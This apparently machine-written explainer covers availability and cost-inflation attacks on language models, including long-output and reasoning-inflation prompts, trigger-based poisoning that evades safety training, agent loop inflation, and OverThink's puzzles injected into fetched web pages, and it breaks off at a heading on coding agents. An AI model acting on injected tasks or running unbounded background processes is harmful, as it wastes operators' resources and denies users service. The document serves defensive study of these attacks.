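# Availability attacks on deployed language models and their safety filters

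## What a request costs and where safety filters sit

An availability attack on a deployed language model is an attempt to delay, block or make unaffordable a service that legitimate users rely on. Often the attacker only needs to make the model produce a very long answer, even if that answer is harmless and correct. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on scarce shared hardware, and their operators usually charge developers by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. Operators also use safety filters, which are any mechanisms that can stop a request or an answer because of its content. These filters exist mainly to prevent misuse, but they also affect availability, because a filter may miss an attack, deny service itself by blocking harmless users, or run out of capacity.

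The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. In an availability breakdown, the attacker interferes with a system so that other users or processes lose "timely and consistent access" to its outputs or functions. In an integrity violation, the attacker forces the system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's. The taxonomy also includes privacy compromise and misuse enablement, where someone circumvents the owner's restrictions on the system. Most safety filters guard against misuse, but a request that involves no misuse can still be an availability attack.

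NIST lists increased computation among the ways to break availability. Another is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a page, file or message, and a model acts on it when reading that source for a user. The victim is often that user, who typed nothing unusual.

### From tokens to dollars

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It handles a request in two phases, called prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes the prompt, many tokens at a time. During decoding, it produces one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again for the next. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that decoding stops when the model emits a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a preset maximum length. The operator therefore knows the prompt's length on arrival, but nobody knows the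 answer's length until decoding ends.

Prices also differ for input and output tokens. Suppose a provider charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.004 plus $0.010, or $0.014. If the same request runs to a cap of 32,000 output tokens, the input still costs $0.004 but the output costs $0.640, for a total of $0.644. The increase comes from generation continuing to the cap, even though the prompt may look no different in size.

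Many recent models generate reasoning tokens, the text they produce while working towards an answer. Providers usually bill these tokens as output and often hide them. A user can therefore read a 500-token reply and pay for 10,000 tokens, which at these prices raises the cost of the request from $0.014 to $0.204. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning models can write long, repetitive analyses of even a sum like 2 + 3.

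A developer whose application uses a metered interface pays for whatever its visitors make the model write, while under a flat subscription the provider absorbs the cost. A thousand stretched requests of the kind above cost $644 instead of $14. An attack that runs up the bill while the service keeps running is called a denial of wallet. A provider can also run out of capacity without an attack. Zhang and colleagues cite the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, where heavy ordinary traffic, combined with an underestimate of how much computation reasoning would need, saturated the hardware and disrupted the service.

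### Why strangers share a chip

Dollar prices hide a second cost, which is time on the hardware. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple model of it for short texts on a single chip. Let the model have N parameters of p bytes each, let the chip read B bytes and perform C arithmetic operations per second, and let b requests run together as a batch. Then:

time per decoding step = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

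chip time per token = time per step / b

The first term inside the maximum is the time to read the parameters from memory, which the chip must do once per step however many requests it is serving. The second is the time to do the arithmetic, which grows with the batch. The two are equal at a batch size of pC / 2B, and below that size extra requests add almost no time to the step.

As an example, a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each might run on a chip that reads 3.2 trillion bytes and performs 10^15 operations a second. Reading the parameters takes 5 milliseconds per step, whether the step generates a token for one request or for each of 312. A lone request therefore uses 5 milliseconds of chip time per token, while a request in a full batch uses about 0.016 milliseconds. Because the saving is so large, providers normally process requests from different users together. Each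 user still waits 5 milliseconds per token, so 500 tokens take 2.5 seconds and 32,000 take 160 seconds.

Erdil's simple case leaves out the key-value cache, which matters for long answers. The model uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, so serving software stores their intermediate results (their "keys" and "values") instead of recomputing them. This cache grows with every token and occupies memory until the request finishes, and the chip has to read it at every step. A worked example in *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) implies roughly 131,000 bytes per stored token. At that size, the normal request above ends with a cache of about 0.2 gigabytes and the stretched one with 4.3 gigabytes. On the imaginary chip, reading 4.3 gigabytes adds about 1.3 milliseconds to a 5-millisecond step, which delays every request in the batch.

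Very long requests slowed other users only slightly when Wang and colleagues tested them on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving system, with an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip and batches of 16. They made between half and three quarters of the requests adversarially long. Other users' wait for a first token rose by only about 3 to 5.7%, and their time per token by about 7%. The effect was small because vLLM uses continuous batching, which gives a finished request's slot to the next request in the queue immediately, so short requests can start and finish while long ones are still running. Older systems held a whole batch until its longest request was done.

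This protection lasts as long as the cache has room. Once it fills, the scheduler must either evict running requests or hold new ones back, and the delay spreads to other users. The experiment covers one small model on one chip, so the percentages will not carry over to a large provider, but the mechanism should. It suggests that length alone hurts whoever pays for the request well before it hurts other users.

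### The amplification factor

Researchers usually report the strength of a cost-inflation attack, which makes each request consume far more computation or money than normal, as an amplification factor. This is the amount a request consumes under attack divided by the amount a comparable normal request consumes, so it depends heavily on which requests count as comparable. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of the field, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) divide by the median for a set of harmless requests that match the attack in model, settings, hardware, batch size and load, and that come from a similar task with a similar normal length. If the attacker started from a particular harmless request, they divide by the amount its clean version consumes. They also insist on choosing the baseline without looking at the length or delay under attack, since the attack would otherwise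 influence the denominator.

Even the choice of what to measure changes the result. The running example has a factor of 64 in output tokens and 46 in dollars, because the cost of the input stays fixed. The choice of normal answer changes it much more:

| Normal answer (tokens) | Normal cost | Cost at the 32,000-token cap | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.006 | $0.644 | 107 |
| 500 | $0.014 | $0.644 | 46 |
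| 2,000 | $0.044 | $0.644 | 15 |
| 8,000 | $0.164 | $0.644 | 4 |

The attack is identical in every row, and the victim's bill under attack is always $0.644. A long prompt also shrinks the factor. With 100,000 tokens of input, the 500-token answer costs $0.41 and the stretched answer $1.04, a factor of about 2.5, though the attacker has added the same 63 cents. Gu and colleagues conclude that when an attack runs to the cap, which the operator chooses, the reported factor depends largely on the ratio of the cap to the normal length.

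Published results also show that a slowdown factor means little without its baseline. DeepSloth attacks image classifiers that normally finish early on easy pictures. When part of the network ran in the cloud, the attack raised average delay to about 11 milliseconds on two standard image collections, from 0.5 milliseconds on one (a factor of 22) and 7.4 milliseconds on the other (a factor of 1.5). Gu and colleagues note that the paper's headline range of 1.5 to 5 used a different denominator, the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spent preparing each picture. The absolute delay is therefore worth asking for every time.

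### One expensive request instead of many cheap ones

In the familiar denial-of-service attack, a flood, the attacker sends so many requests, or such large ones, that they fill the network connection or the server's tables. Operators respond with rate limits, traffic filters and spare capacity. A cost-inflation attack can use just a few well-formed requests of ordinary size, each of which triggers a disproportionate amount of work inside the system, so limits on the number and size of requests may not stop it.

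Gu and colleagues compare this with attacks on regular expressions, the search patterns that programs use to check things like e-mail addresses. When one way of fitting the pattern to the text fails, some pattern-matching software backs up and tries another. For certain badly written patterns, each extra character in the text can double the number of ways to try, so a string of thirty characters that almost matches can require about a billion attempts, even though it is short enough to pass any size limit. Programmers can fix this by switching to a matcher whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Language models have no equally simple fix, because people sometimes want a long answer, and a model that could never give one would be a worse product.

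The idea reached machine learning in June 2020, when Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues published *Sponge Examples*. A neural network can use very different amounts of time and energy on two inputs of the same size, and they searched for inputs that made it use the most. Translation models were among the most vulnerable, partly because unfamiliar strings break into more tokens and partly because the output could grow longer. The inputs raised energy use on graphics chips about 4-fold for one English–French system and about 31-fold for an English–German one.

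They also tested a live service, Microsoft's Azure translator, and 50-character inputs raised its response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Six seconds is slow for a line of text, but the 6,000-fold increase is the most quoted number in the paper and the least informative, because the starting time was so short and the researchers did not know what optimisations Azure applied. They suspected that it cached earlier translations.

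Later attacks on translation models directly targeted the end-of-sequence token. According to Gu and colleagues, NMTSloth (2022) increased delay on ordinary processors by 85% to 3,153% by changing a single character or token. Its developers also found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had output caps between 500 and 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. Attackers now have much more room to lengthen outputs, as Wang and colleagues put the output limit of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro at 65,000 tokens.

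In many of these attacks, the answer stays correct or at least plausible. Operators will miss such attacks if they monitor only answer quality, so they also have to track time and token counts.

### Where the filters stand

A request to a modern service can meet several safety filters on its way, and they differ a good deal in what they cost.

Developers train the model itself to decline certain requests, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. Trained refusal needs no extra component and is usually cheap. If the model answers the 1,000-token request above with a 50-token refusal, the bill is $0.005 instead of $0.014. However, a reasoning model may reason before it declines, and that reasoning costs as much per token as any other.

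A classifier filter is a separate model that reads the user's input, the main model's output or both, and returns a score or a label. Because it doesn't write a long answer, its cost is nearly fixed for a text of given length, and an attacker cannot raise that cost by making it produce more output. Suppose a classifier costs $0.40 per million tokens, a tenth of the main model's input price. Checking all 1,500 tokens of the normal exchange once then adds $0.0006, or about 4%, to the exchange's cost of $0.014. The actual increase depends on the size of the classifier and on how often it reads the answer while the main model is generating it.

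The delay from a safety check depends on where the operator puts it. A classifier that must approve the input before the main model starts adds its whole running time to the wait for the first token, while one that runs alongside the main model can add much less. On the output side, the operator can hold the answer until all of it has been generated and checked, which delays even the first token. The operator can instead check the text as it streams and cut it off if the classifier flags it, but the user may already have read some of what the filter was meant to stop. NIST warns that attackers can also target these detection systems, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

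Reasoning guards are mostly used with agents, which are language models that work in a loop and use tools such as a browser or a command line. Before the agent acts, a second language model reads the proposed action and its context, writes an analysis and then gives a verdict. The analysis can help with cases that a bare score would get wrong, but it brings back the decoding loop, and its length depends on what the guard reads. At the prices above, a guard that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 costs $0.014 per action, as much as the whole normal exchange, or $0.28 for an agent that takes 20 actions. At 100 tokens a second, the guard also delays each action by three seconds, which adds a minute to the task. Gu and colleagues count guardrails among the resources that many requests share, so a slow verdict on one agent's action can hold up other agents in the queue.

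All of these filters sometimes block harmless requests or answers, which are called false positives, and sometimes let harmful ones through. If a filter blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, a service that receives a million of them a day is unavailable for 5,000, even without an attacker. Operators can usually lower that rate by raising the score required to block a request, but the filter then lets more harmful requests through.

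Operators also have to decide what happens when a filter doesn't return a result in time because it has crashed or is overloaded. A system that fails open lets the request through, which keeps the service running but means that anyone who can overload the filter can bypass it. A system that fails closed blocks the request. This keeps the protection in place, but overloading the filter then cuts off service for everyone whose requests pass through it. The choice can vary by request. A bank's assistant could fail closed when a customer asks it to move money and fail open when the customer asks for a branch's opening hours.

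## Prompts that make a model write or reason to its limit

The simplest cost-inflation attacker is a user with an ordinary account. They ask for something harmless, the model answers at enormous length, and a filter for dangerous content finds none. Whether the attack succeeds depends on when the model stops.

A little probability helps here. Suppose that at every step the model has the same chance h of emitting the end-of-sequence token, and that the operator cuts answers off at B tokens. Then:

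average length = (1 − (1 − h)^B) / h

Without a cap, the average length is 1/h. An average of 500 tokens therefore means a 0.2% chance of stopping at each step, and cutting that chance to 0.02% raises the average to 5,000. In real answers, h is close to zero in mid-sentence and jumps where the text could reasonably end. The formula still gives a lower bound on the average length if h is the highest chance of stopping at any step, and *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way in a proof about its own attack.

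### Three ways to keep a model writing

Engorgio, an attack from late 2024, targets h directly by searching for an input that makes the end-of-sequence token less likely throughout the answer. The search requires the model's weights, so the attacker must have a copy of the model or hope that an input found on one model also works on another. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) cites a 2- to 13-fold increase in output length, with partial transfer between models.

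Newer models seem to resist Engorgio better. Miao and colleagues re-ran it on three reasoning models: R1-7b (a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1), QwQ-32b and gpt-oss-20b. It lengthened answers by a factor of only 1.2 to 3.6 on three sets of mathematics questions, and R1-7b's answers to programming tasks became 17% shorter. They were comparing Engorgio with their own attack and had little reason to tune it, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. But their explanation for the weak result is plausible. The attacker has to keep the probability of stopping low over thousands of steps, but the model picks each token partly at random, and one unexpected token can lead to text the attacker didn't optimise for.

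A second approach is to get the model to repeat itself. Zhang and colleagues cite 2022 work which found that once a model starts repeating a passage, the probability of repeating it again rises quickly. Induction heads, components of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it, are part of the cause. Each repetition gives them another occurrence to copy. Other researchers see repetition as a fallback for when the model has no plausible continuation. LoopLLM, a 2025 attack, uses the model's uncertainty about the next token to guide a search for inputs that make the model loop.

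A repetition attack from early 2024 has mixed results on newer models. In tests by Miao and colleagues, it lengthened R1-7b's answers to school mathematics questions from 424 to 1,159 tokens, but shortened QwQ-32b's answers by 14 to 20% on all three question sets. Literal loops are also easy to detect because software can count repeated phrases.

In the third approach, the attacker sets a task whose proper answer is very long, which requires no manipulation of the model's internals. AutoDoS, also from 2024, automatically builds requests that branch into many sub-questions, each calling for detail. It works on models whose weights the attacker cannot see, and Feiglin and colleagues cite it as increasing delay more than 250-fold.

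Their own benchmark doesn't even use an automated search against the target. It consists of plain requests of nine kinds, such as asking for an enormous number of items, the full text of an old book, or a story with no end. They sent 100 requests of each kind, four times each, to nine models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and capped answers at 5,000 tokens. All nine models wrote longer answers to these requests than to ordinary ones from a public collection of conversations. Answers hit the cap most often when the request explicitly demanded great length or the task's output broke into unusually many tokens.

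Trained refusals did not reliably keep answers short. Models refused 45 to 93% of requests to list every member of a vast category, usually in under 1,000 tokens. GPT-5 refused only 10% of requests for an answer of a fixed, enormous length, while Gemma-2-9B refused 78%. For some kinds of request, several models wrote almost to the cap in answers that a judging model classed as refusals. They said the task was too long, offered a short version, and then produced several thousand tokens anyway.

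Feiglin and colleagues tried one defence, a fixed reminder to be concise, added to every request. It shortened the long answers on most models, though it did little about the token-heavy tasks. The trouble is what it did to ordinary requests:

| Model | Normal tokens | With reminder | Fully answered, normal | Fully answered, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 | 1,365 | 93% | 94% |
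| Claude Sonnet | 310 | 112 | 90% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 | 51 | 93% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 950 | 70 | 78% | 33% |

Most of the lost answers became partial answers rather than failures. Even so, an operator of Gemini 2.5 Flash would give nearly two in five users a worse answer every day to guard against an attack that might come once a year. The study did not measure whether long answers delayed other users.

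The last of the three approaches looks the most durable because it relies on the model doing what people ask. Miao and colleagues included a plain written instruction to be exhaustive as a baseline, and it made gpt-oss-20b's answers 2.4 to 5.2 times as long. It lengthened answers more than Engorgio, which needs the model's weights, on all three question sets.

### Reasoning models

An attacker can make a reasoning model produce extra tokens in its reasoning as well as its answer, and long reasoning is often what the customer is paying for. Gu and colleagues note that ReasoningBomb, a recent attack of this kind, reportedly drew tens of thousands of reasoning tokens from a single innocuous-looking prompt. An attacker can also plant a reasoning-heavy task in a web page that the model reads for someone else, as in the OverThink attack.

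Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *ThinkTrap* that an outsider can find short prompts that produce long outputs, using only the length of the model's replies as feedback. They tested the method on eight models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. They compared it with four other attacks that need no access to the weights, including hard open-ended questions and an adaptation of the sponge examples from 2020. ThinkTrap produced the longest outputs on seven of the eight models. The exception was Llama 3.2, where the sponge method did better when the search budget was small.

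For four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the search used about 10,000 tokens, which cost 10 cents on Gemini and 2 cents on DeepSeek. But the cap makes it hard to judge how bad the result is. An answer of 4,096 tokens is unremarkable for a reasoning model, and Li and colleagues report lengths as a share of the cap and do not give the length of a normal answer for comparison.

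The Chatter Attack, published in 2026, has a headline factor of 31.5. It steers only the first few words of the output towards an expression of doubt, rather than controlling a long output token by token. A reasoning model that starts this way tends to keep reconsidering. The full version, which requires access to the weights, also strengthens the influence of that opening on later text and keeps the model's predictions uncertain, so that it does not settle on an answer. Miao and colleagues compared this version and a second one that does not need the weights with more than ten baselines, on the three models already named. They also tried the second version on the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The cap for the three smaller models was 16,384 tokens.

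| Model and task | Normal tokens | Under attack | Factor | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7b, school mathematics | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 | 12,922 |
| R1-7b, harder mathematics | 1,271 | 9,578 | 7.5 | 8,307 |
| gpt-oss-20b, school mathematics | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 | 1,727 |
| QwQ-32b, school mathematics | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 | 2,307 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, school mathematics | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 | 2,620 |
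| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, expert exam questions | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 | 7,310 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, command-line tasks | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 | 9,336 |

The 31.5 comes from the smallest model on its easiest questions, and every other figure in the table is far lower. Prompts made for one model also lost most of their effect on another. Those found on gpt-oss-20b lengthened the answers of OpenAI's o3 by a factor of 1.9 to 2.7, and those found on R1-7b lengthened the full DeepSeek-R1's answers on school mathematics by a factor of 1.2.

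The attack also reduced R1-7b's accuracy on the harder mathematics from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because the model reached the cap before giving a result. An operator who tracks unfinished answers would notice this. The model-level defences that Miao and colleagues tested helped only partly. Telling R1-7b to keep its reasoning brief cut the 13,346 tokens to 5,088 at best, still 12 times normal, and accuracy under attack fell from 70% to 35%.

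The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether operators should make the model's token choices more or less random to defend against such attacks. More randomness shortened the Chatter Attack's outputs on R1-7b, from about 15,000 tokens at the lowest setting to 8,400 at the highest, but it lengthened outputs in the ThinkTrap experiments.

### What other users notice

Both groups also attacked servers of their own. Miao and colleagues ran R1-7b with vLLM on a single data-centre chip and made 10% of the requests attacks. The number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, the average wait for a first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, and generation slowed from 79 to 60 tokens a second. Users wouldn't notice the extra 18 milliseconds, but a 500-token answer would take 8.3 seconds to generate instead of 6.3, which is annoying but not an outage. The cache was only 17% full at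 this 10% share. When attacks made up a larger share of the traffic, they took over the cache and the server became severely congested.

ThinkTrap's server fared far worse. Li and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards, set the cap at 32,768 tokens, and sent 10 attack prompts a minute. Each prompt kept the server busy for around four minutes, so prompts arrived much faster than the server could finish them. After about 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. They report that throughput in their experiments fell as low as 1% of normal. This server ran on a general-purpose software library, without the continuous batching that lets vLLM fit short requests in between long ones. The two results suggest that the hardware and serving software matter at least as much as the prompt. Neither group tried to overload a commercial provider,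 which has much more of both.

Capping output length worked much better on vLLM than on the consumer cards. On vLLM, a cap of 8,192 tokens reduced the number of requests in progress from 17.4 to 6.2. On the consumer cards, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the service still slowed down a lot at 256. Only a cap of 128 tokens kept it stable, but answers that short would be useless for most purposes.

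Limiting each user's request rate hardly helped on vLLM (16.4 requests in progress instead of 17.4), because the attackers sent requests no faster than other users. Loop detection caught fewer than 5% of the attack outputs, because the model keeps working through the same problem in new words. Li and colleagues also saw a detector fail, with the service collapsing after a few dozen attack prompts. Screening inputs for improbable text left 11 requests in progress on vLLM, compared with 9.1 under loop detection.

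Miao and colleagues also had a second language model judge whether each chain of reasoning was excessive, and suspended accounts after three were judged excessive. This reduced the load as much as the cap did, but the judge missed up to 65.6% of the attacks and could only assess the reasoning after the model had finished it. Long reasoning on a hard problem looks much the same whether the request is legitimate or an attack. In ThinkTrap's tests, making long requests take turns with others protected the service better, but disadvantaged users who needed long answers.

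### How the cap sets the factor

Many of these headline numbers depend as much on the operator's settings as on the attack. The stopping formula shows why. Take a normal answer of 500 tokens, and suppose that an attack cuts the chance of stopping at each step to a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of its normal value. The factor then depends on the cap like this:

| Chance of stopping cut to | Cap of 4,096 | Cap of 16,384 | Cap of 32,000 |
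|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 1/100 | 7.9 | 27.9 | 47.3 |
| 1/1,000 | 8.2 | 32.2 | 62.0 |
| Never stops | 8.2 | 32.8 | 64.0 |

In the first column, the attacks look nearly the same, although the third is a hundred times stronger than the first by the only measure the attacker controls. In the third row, a single attack seems to grow almost eightfold across the columns. Any attack that reliably reaches the 32,000-token cap gets the same value of 64, whether it suppresses the end-of-sequence token, causes loops, or asks for a very long list.

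The published experiments have ceilings of this kind. For R1-7b on school mathematics, the highest possible factor was 16,384 divided by 424, or 38.7, and the Chatter Attack reached 31.5. On the harder questions, the ceiling was only 12.9. In BenchOverflow, GPT-5's ordinary answers averaged 1,933 tokens, so its factor could not exceed 2.6 under the 5,000-token cap. Claude Sonnet's averaged 310 tokens, which allowed a factor of up to 16. Ranking the two models by factor would therefore make GPT-5 look more resistant largely because its ordinary answers are longer.

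The token cap doesn't explain all the results. QwQ-32b had the same 16,384-token cap as R1-7b and a ceiling of 16.5 on school mathematics, but it reached only 3.3. A result that far below the ceiling is informative about the model and the attack, whereas one close to the ceiling mostly reflects the cap.

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides the length of the output by the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. This avoids having to choose a normal answer for comparison. The paper's stronger attack made Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, write 2.7 times its window on average, and 46% of trials ran to the token limit. But dividing by the window is also awkward, because a long output scores low when the window is large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a window of a million tokens, so the 15,316 tokens it wrote on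 command-line tasks would score about 0.015.

The attack's factor was 11.9 on school mathematics and only 2.6 on those command-line tasks, but it added 2,620 tokens per request to the first and 9,336 to the second. At $20 per million output tokens, the added tokens cost 5 cents and 19 cents. An operator who pays for them therefore learns much more from the tokens added per request, together with the cap, than from the factor.

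### Training a model not to stop

ThinkTrap took prompts from a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs and tested them on other models. They mostly failed on other Llama models, with answers under 800 tokens, but often worked on Qwen models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek data. Li and colleagues infer that the weakness enters during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, including when to end them.

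Someone who can slip examples into that data can therefore teach the opposite. Researchers described one such attack, denial-of-service poisoning, in 2024. As Feiglin and colleagues summarise it, the poisoned examples suppress the end-of-sequence token so that the model keeps generating, and the attack affects both open models and closed ones behind a paid interface. Developers are at risk if they fine-tune on text from strangers or use a model that someone else has fine-tuned. Gu and colleagues class poisoning as persistent because its effect carries over to later requests without further work by the attacker.

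Developers usually give a model safety training after fine-tuning, but there are good reasons to doubt that this repairs the damage. Training corrects the behaviour that its examples bring out. If the poison acts only when a certain trigger appears in the request, and no safety example contains the trigger, the model stops normally throughout safety training and there is no error to correct. Safety training also mostly concerns the content of answers, and an endless harmless answer breaks no content rule. The overlong refusals in BenchOverflow also suggest that a model can learn to decline a task without learning to be brief.

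Testing the model for long answers before release also misses this attack, because the testers don't know the trigger. A cap on output length still works, because it cuts off the answer regardless of why the model failed to end it.

### Agents and chains of tool calls

An output cap limits one answer, but an agent produces one at every step of its loop, and each time the model processes the whole history again. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 1,000 tokens, of which the model writes 200 and the tool returns 800. At the prices used earlier:

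| Steps | Input tokens read | Output tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | 1,000 | $0.10 |
| 50 | 1,325,000 | 10,000 | $5.50 |

Ten times as many steps cost 55 times as much, because the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. No single reply is longer than 200 tokens, so a cap on reply length has no effect, and a monitor that checks each call separately detects nothing unusual. Many providers charge less for text that the model has already processed, which would reduce the increase, but a long chain would still be expensive.

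Beyond Max Tokens exploits this weakness. Gu and colleagues classify it as an attack that arrives through material the agent takes in, such as a tool's description, and inflates the agent's pattern of calls. The attacker is whoever supplies the tool, and the user who gave the agent a normal task pays the bill.

Zhang and colleagues describe several related problems. LeechHijack adds extra work chosen by the attacker to an agent's loop while the results still look normal, so the victim pays for someone else's computation. CORBA spreads a self-copying prompt through a group of agents, which then keep giving one another work. Agents that operate a computer can waste resources even without an attacker, by starting background processes that have no stopping condition and keep running on the server.

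## OverThink: hidden extra reasoning that content filters do not flag

OverThink is an attack on assistants that search the web or read files, carried out by someone who is neither the user nor the operator. The attacker puts a harmless but laborious task, such as a logic puzzle, into a web page, document or code repository. When a user later asks an ordinary question and the application fetches that source, the model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, at the operator's expense, before giving the user a correct answer.

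Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OVERTHINK*, state the attacker's goal formally. Let R(q, z) be the number of reasoning tokens a model writes for question q and source z. The attacker looks for an altered source z* that does the following:

maximise the average of R(q, z*), while answer(q, z*) ≈ answer(q, z)

The second condition makes the attack hard to notice. Unlike many victims of the Chatter Attack, the user gets the right answer. The user is also usually on a flat subscription or a free plan, and so never sees a bill for the extra reasoning.

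The attack does make the victim wait longer. OpenAI's o1 normally writes about 640 tokens, including reasoning, to answer a factual question from a Wikipedia article, but about 7,220 under attack. At 100 tokens a second, the wait grows from 6 seconds to 72. Most people would notice that, though they might blame a slow server.

The best puzzles for the attacker are those that make models use the most tokens, which are not the ones people find hardest. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

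### Nine models and three sets of questions

A September 2026 revision of the paper covers nine models in its main experiment: o1, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7, and reasoning models from xAI (Grok) and Mistral. The questions included 100 from FreshQA, which come with long Wikipedia articles, 100 from SQuAD, which come with short passages, and 150 from MuSR, whose stories require several steps of inference, such as working out who committed a murder. The researchers inserted the puzzle into the source themselves, so the results assume that the application has already fetched the attacker's page.

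This experiment used a generic version of the attack, which fits any document. These are the average reasoning tokens and accuracy for seven of the models, first without and then with the attack:

| Model | FreshQA tokens | FreshQA accuracy | SQuAD tokens | Murder mystery tokens | Murder mystery accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 91% → 95% | 160 → 7,440 | 1,300 → 7,710 | 74% → 72% |
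| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 76% → 72% | 160 → 6,120 | 1,180 → 5,680 | 58% → 66% |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 84% → 80% | 150 → 2,940 | 1,030 → 5,770 | 80% → 74% |
| o3-mini | 560 → 2,180 | 88% → 84% | 140 → 4,900 | 650 → 4,920 | 60% → 50% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 78% → 83% | 140 → 2,870 | 670 → 1,810 | 80% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 89% → 87% | 220 → 4,450 | 380 → 710 | 58% → 52% |
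| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 | 60% → 60% | 260 → 3,490 | 800 → 3,980 | 68% → 60% |

In the paper's headline results, OverThink multiplied o1's reasoning tokens by 13 on FreshQA and 46 on SQuAD, and o4-mini's by 12 on MuSR stories about where people will look for an object. The factor of 46 is much less alarming than it sounds, because SQuAD questions normally need only 160 tokens. The puzzle added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning regardless of the question, or about 13 to 15 cents at $20 per million tokens.

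The attack had little effect on accuracy for most models on the factual questions. FreshQA scores changed by −4 to +5 points, and on SQuAD only Grok lost more than a point, falling from 100% to 90%. Accuracy suffered more on the murder mysteries, where eight of the nine models did worse under attack, by 2 to 14 points. With about 50 stories, one answer changes a model's score by about two points, so any single drop could be chance, but it is probably not chance that eight models dropped.

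A language model also judged whether the answers kept to the user's subject, and every model scored 93% or higher. An answer can score well on this measure even if it includes a little text that belongs to the puzzle. In one published example, a correct answer about Mars landings ends with a stray "true".

The attacker can lengthen the reasoning further by fitting the puzzle to a particular page and optimising it with an automated search. This raised GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA to 15,500 tokens, compared with 3,600 for the generic version in the same test, and accuracy stayed at 86%. Kumar and colleagues did not run the optimised version on all nine models because it would have cost too much.

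An attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model. Puzzles tuned on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than those tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Transferred puzzles had a weaker effect on o1-mini, increasing its reasoning 4- to 6-fold. The Chatter Attack's prompts transferred less well, probably because they depend on how one model behaves, whereas a sudoku takes many steps for any model that tries to solve it.

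### Models that ignore the puzzle

OverThink's effect varies widely between models. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ExtendAttack* as a baseline for their own attack. On a standard set of programming problems, o3-mini's output rose from 839 to 9,200 tokens, but o3's rose only from 769 to 951, because o3 tended to dismiss the puzzle as irrelevant. Two open models engaged with the puzzle too much. One of them, QwQ-32B, lost track of its real task, and its accuracy on a harder set of programming problems fell from 63.3% to 15.3%.

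Zhu and colleagues stood to benefit if the baseline performed poorly, and they attached one fixed puzzle to tasks that need no outside source, where it was bound to look odd. Even so, the o3 result is the best evidence that a capable model can learn to ignore such puzzles. It is also evidence against the OverThink paper's claim that newer models are more vulnerable than older ones.

Kumar and colleagues base that claim on FreshQA. Under attack, GPT-5 used 3,610 tokens and o3-mini, released seven months earlier, used 2,180. But on SQuAD, GPT-5 used 2,940 and o3-mini used 4,900. Newer models may well use more tokens on the puzzles they attempt, but whether they attempt them seems to depend on the model and the setting.

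*CODE* (2026) describes another attack, which prolongs reasoning through contradictions between retrieved documents. Kumar and colleagues also added irrelevant detail to pictures, such as captions in other languages, and asked models simple questions about the object shown. The added detail increased reasoning by a factor of 2.7 for Kimi K2.6, 2.2 for GPT-5 and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.

For a robot, the delay caused by extra reasoning matters more than the cost. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, placed readable text in road scenes and gave the images to models that choose a vehicle's next action. The strongest text made a decision take up to 6.96 times as long. Text printed on a physical sign still slowed decisions by a factor of up to 4.74.

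### Coding agents

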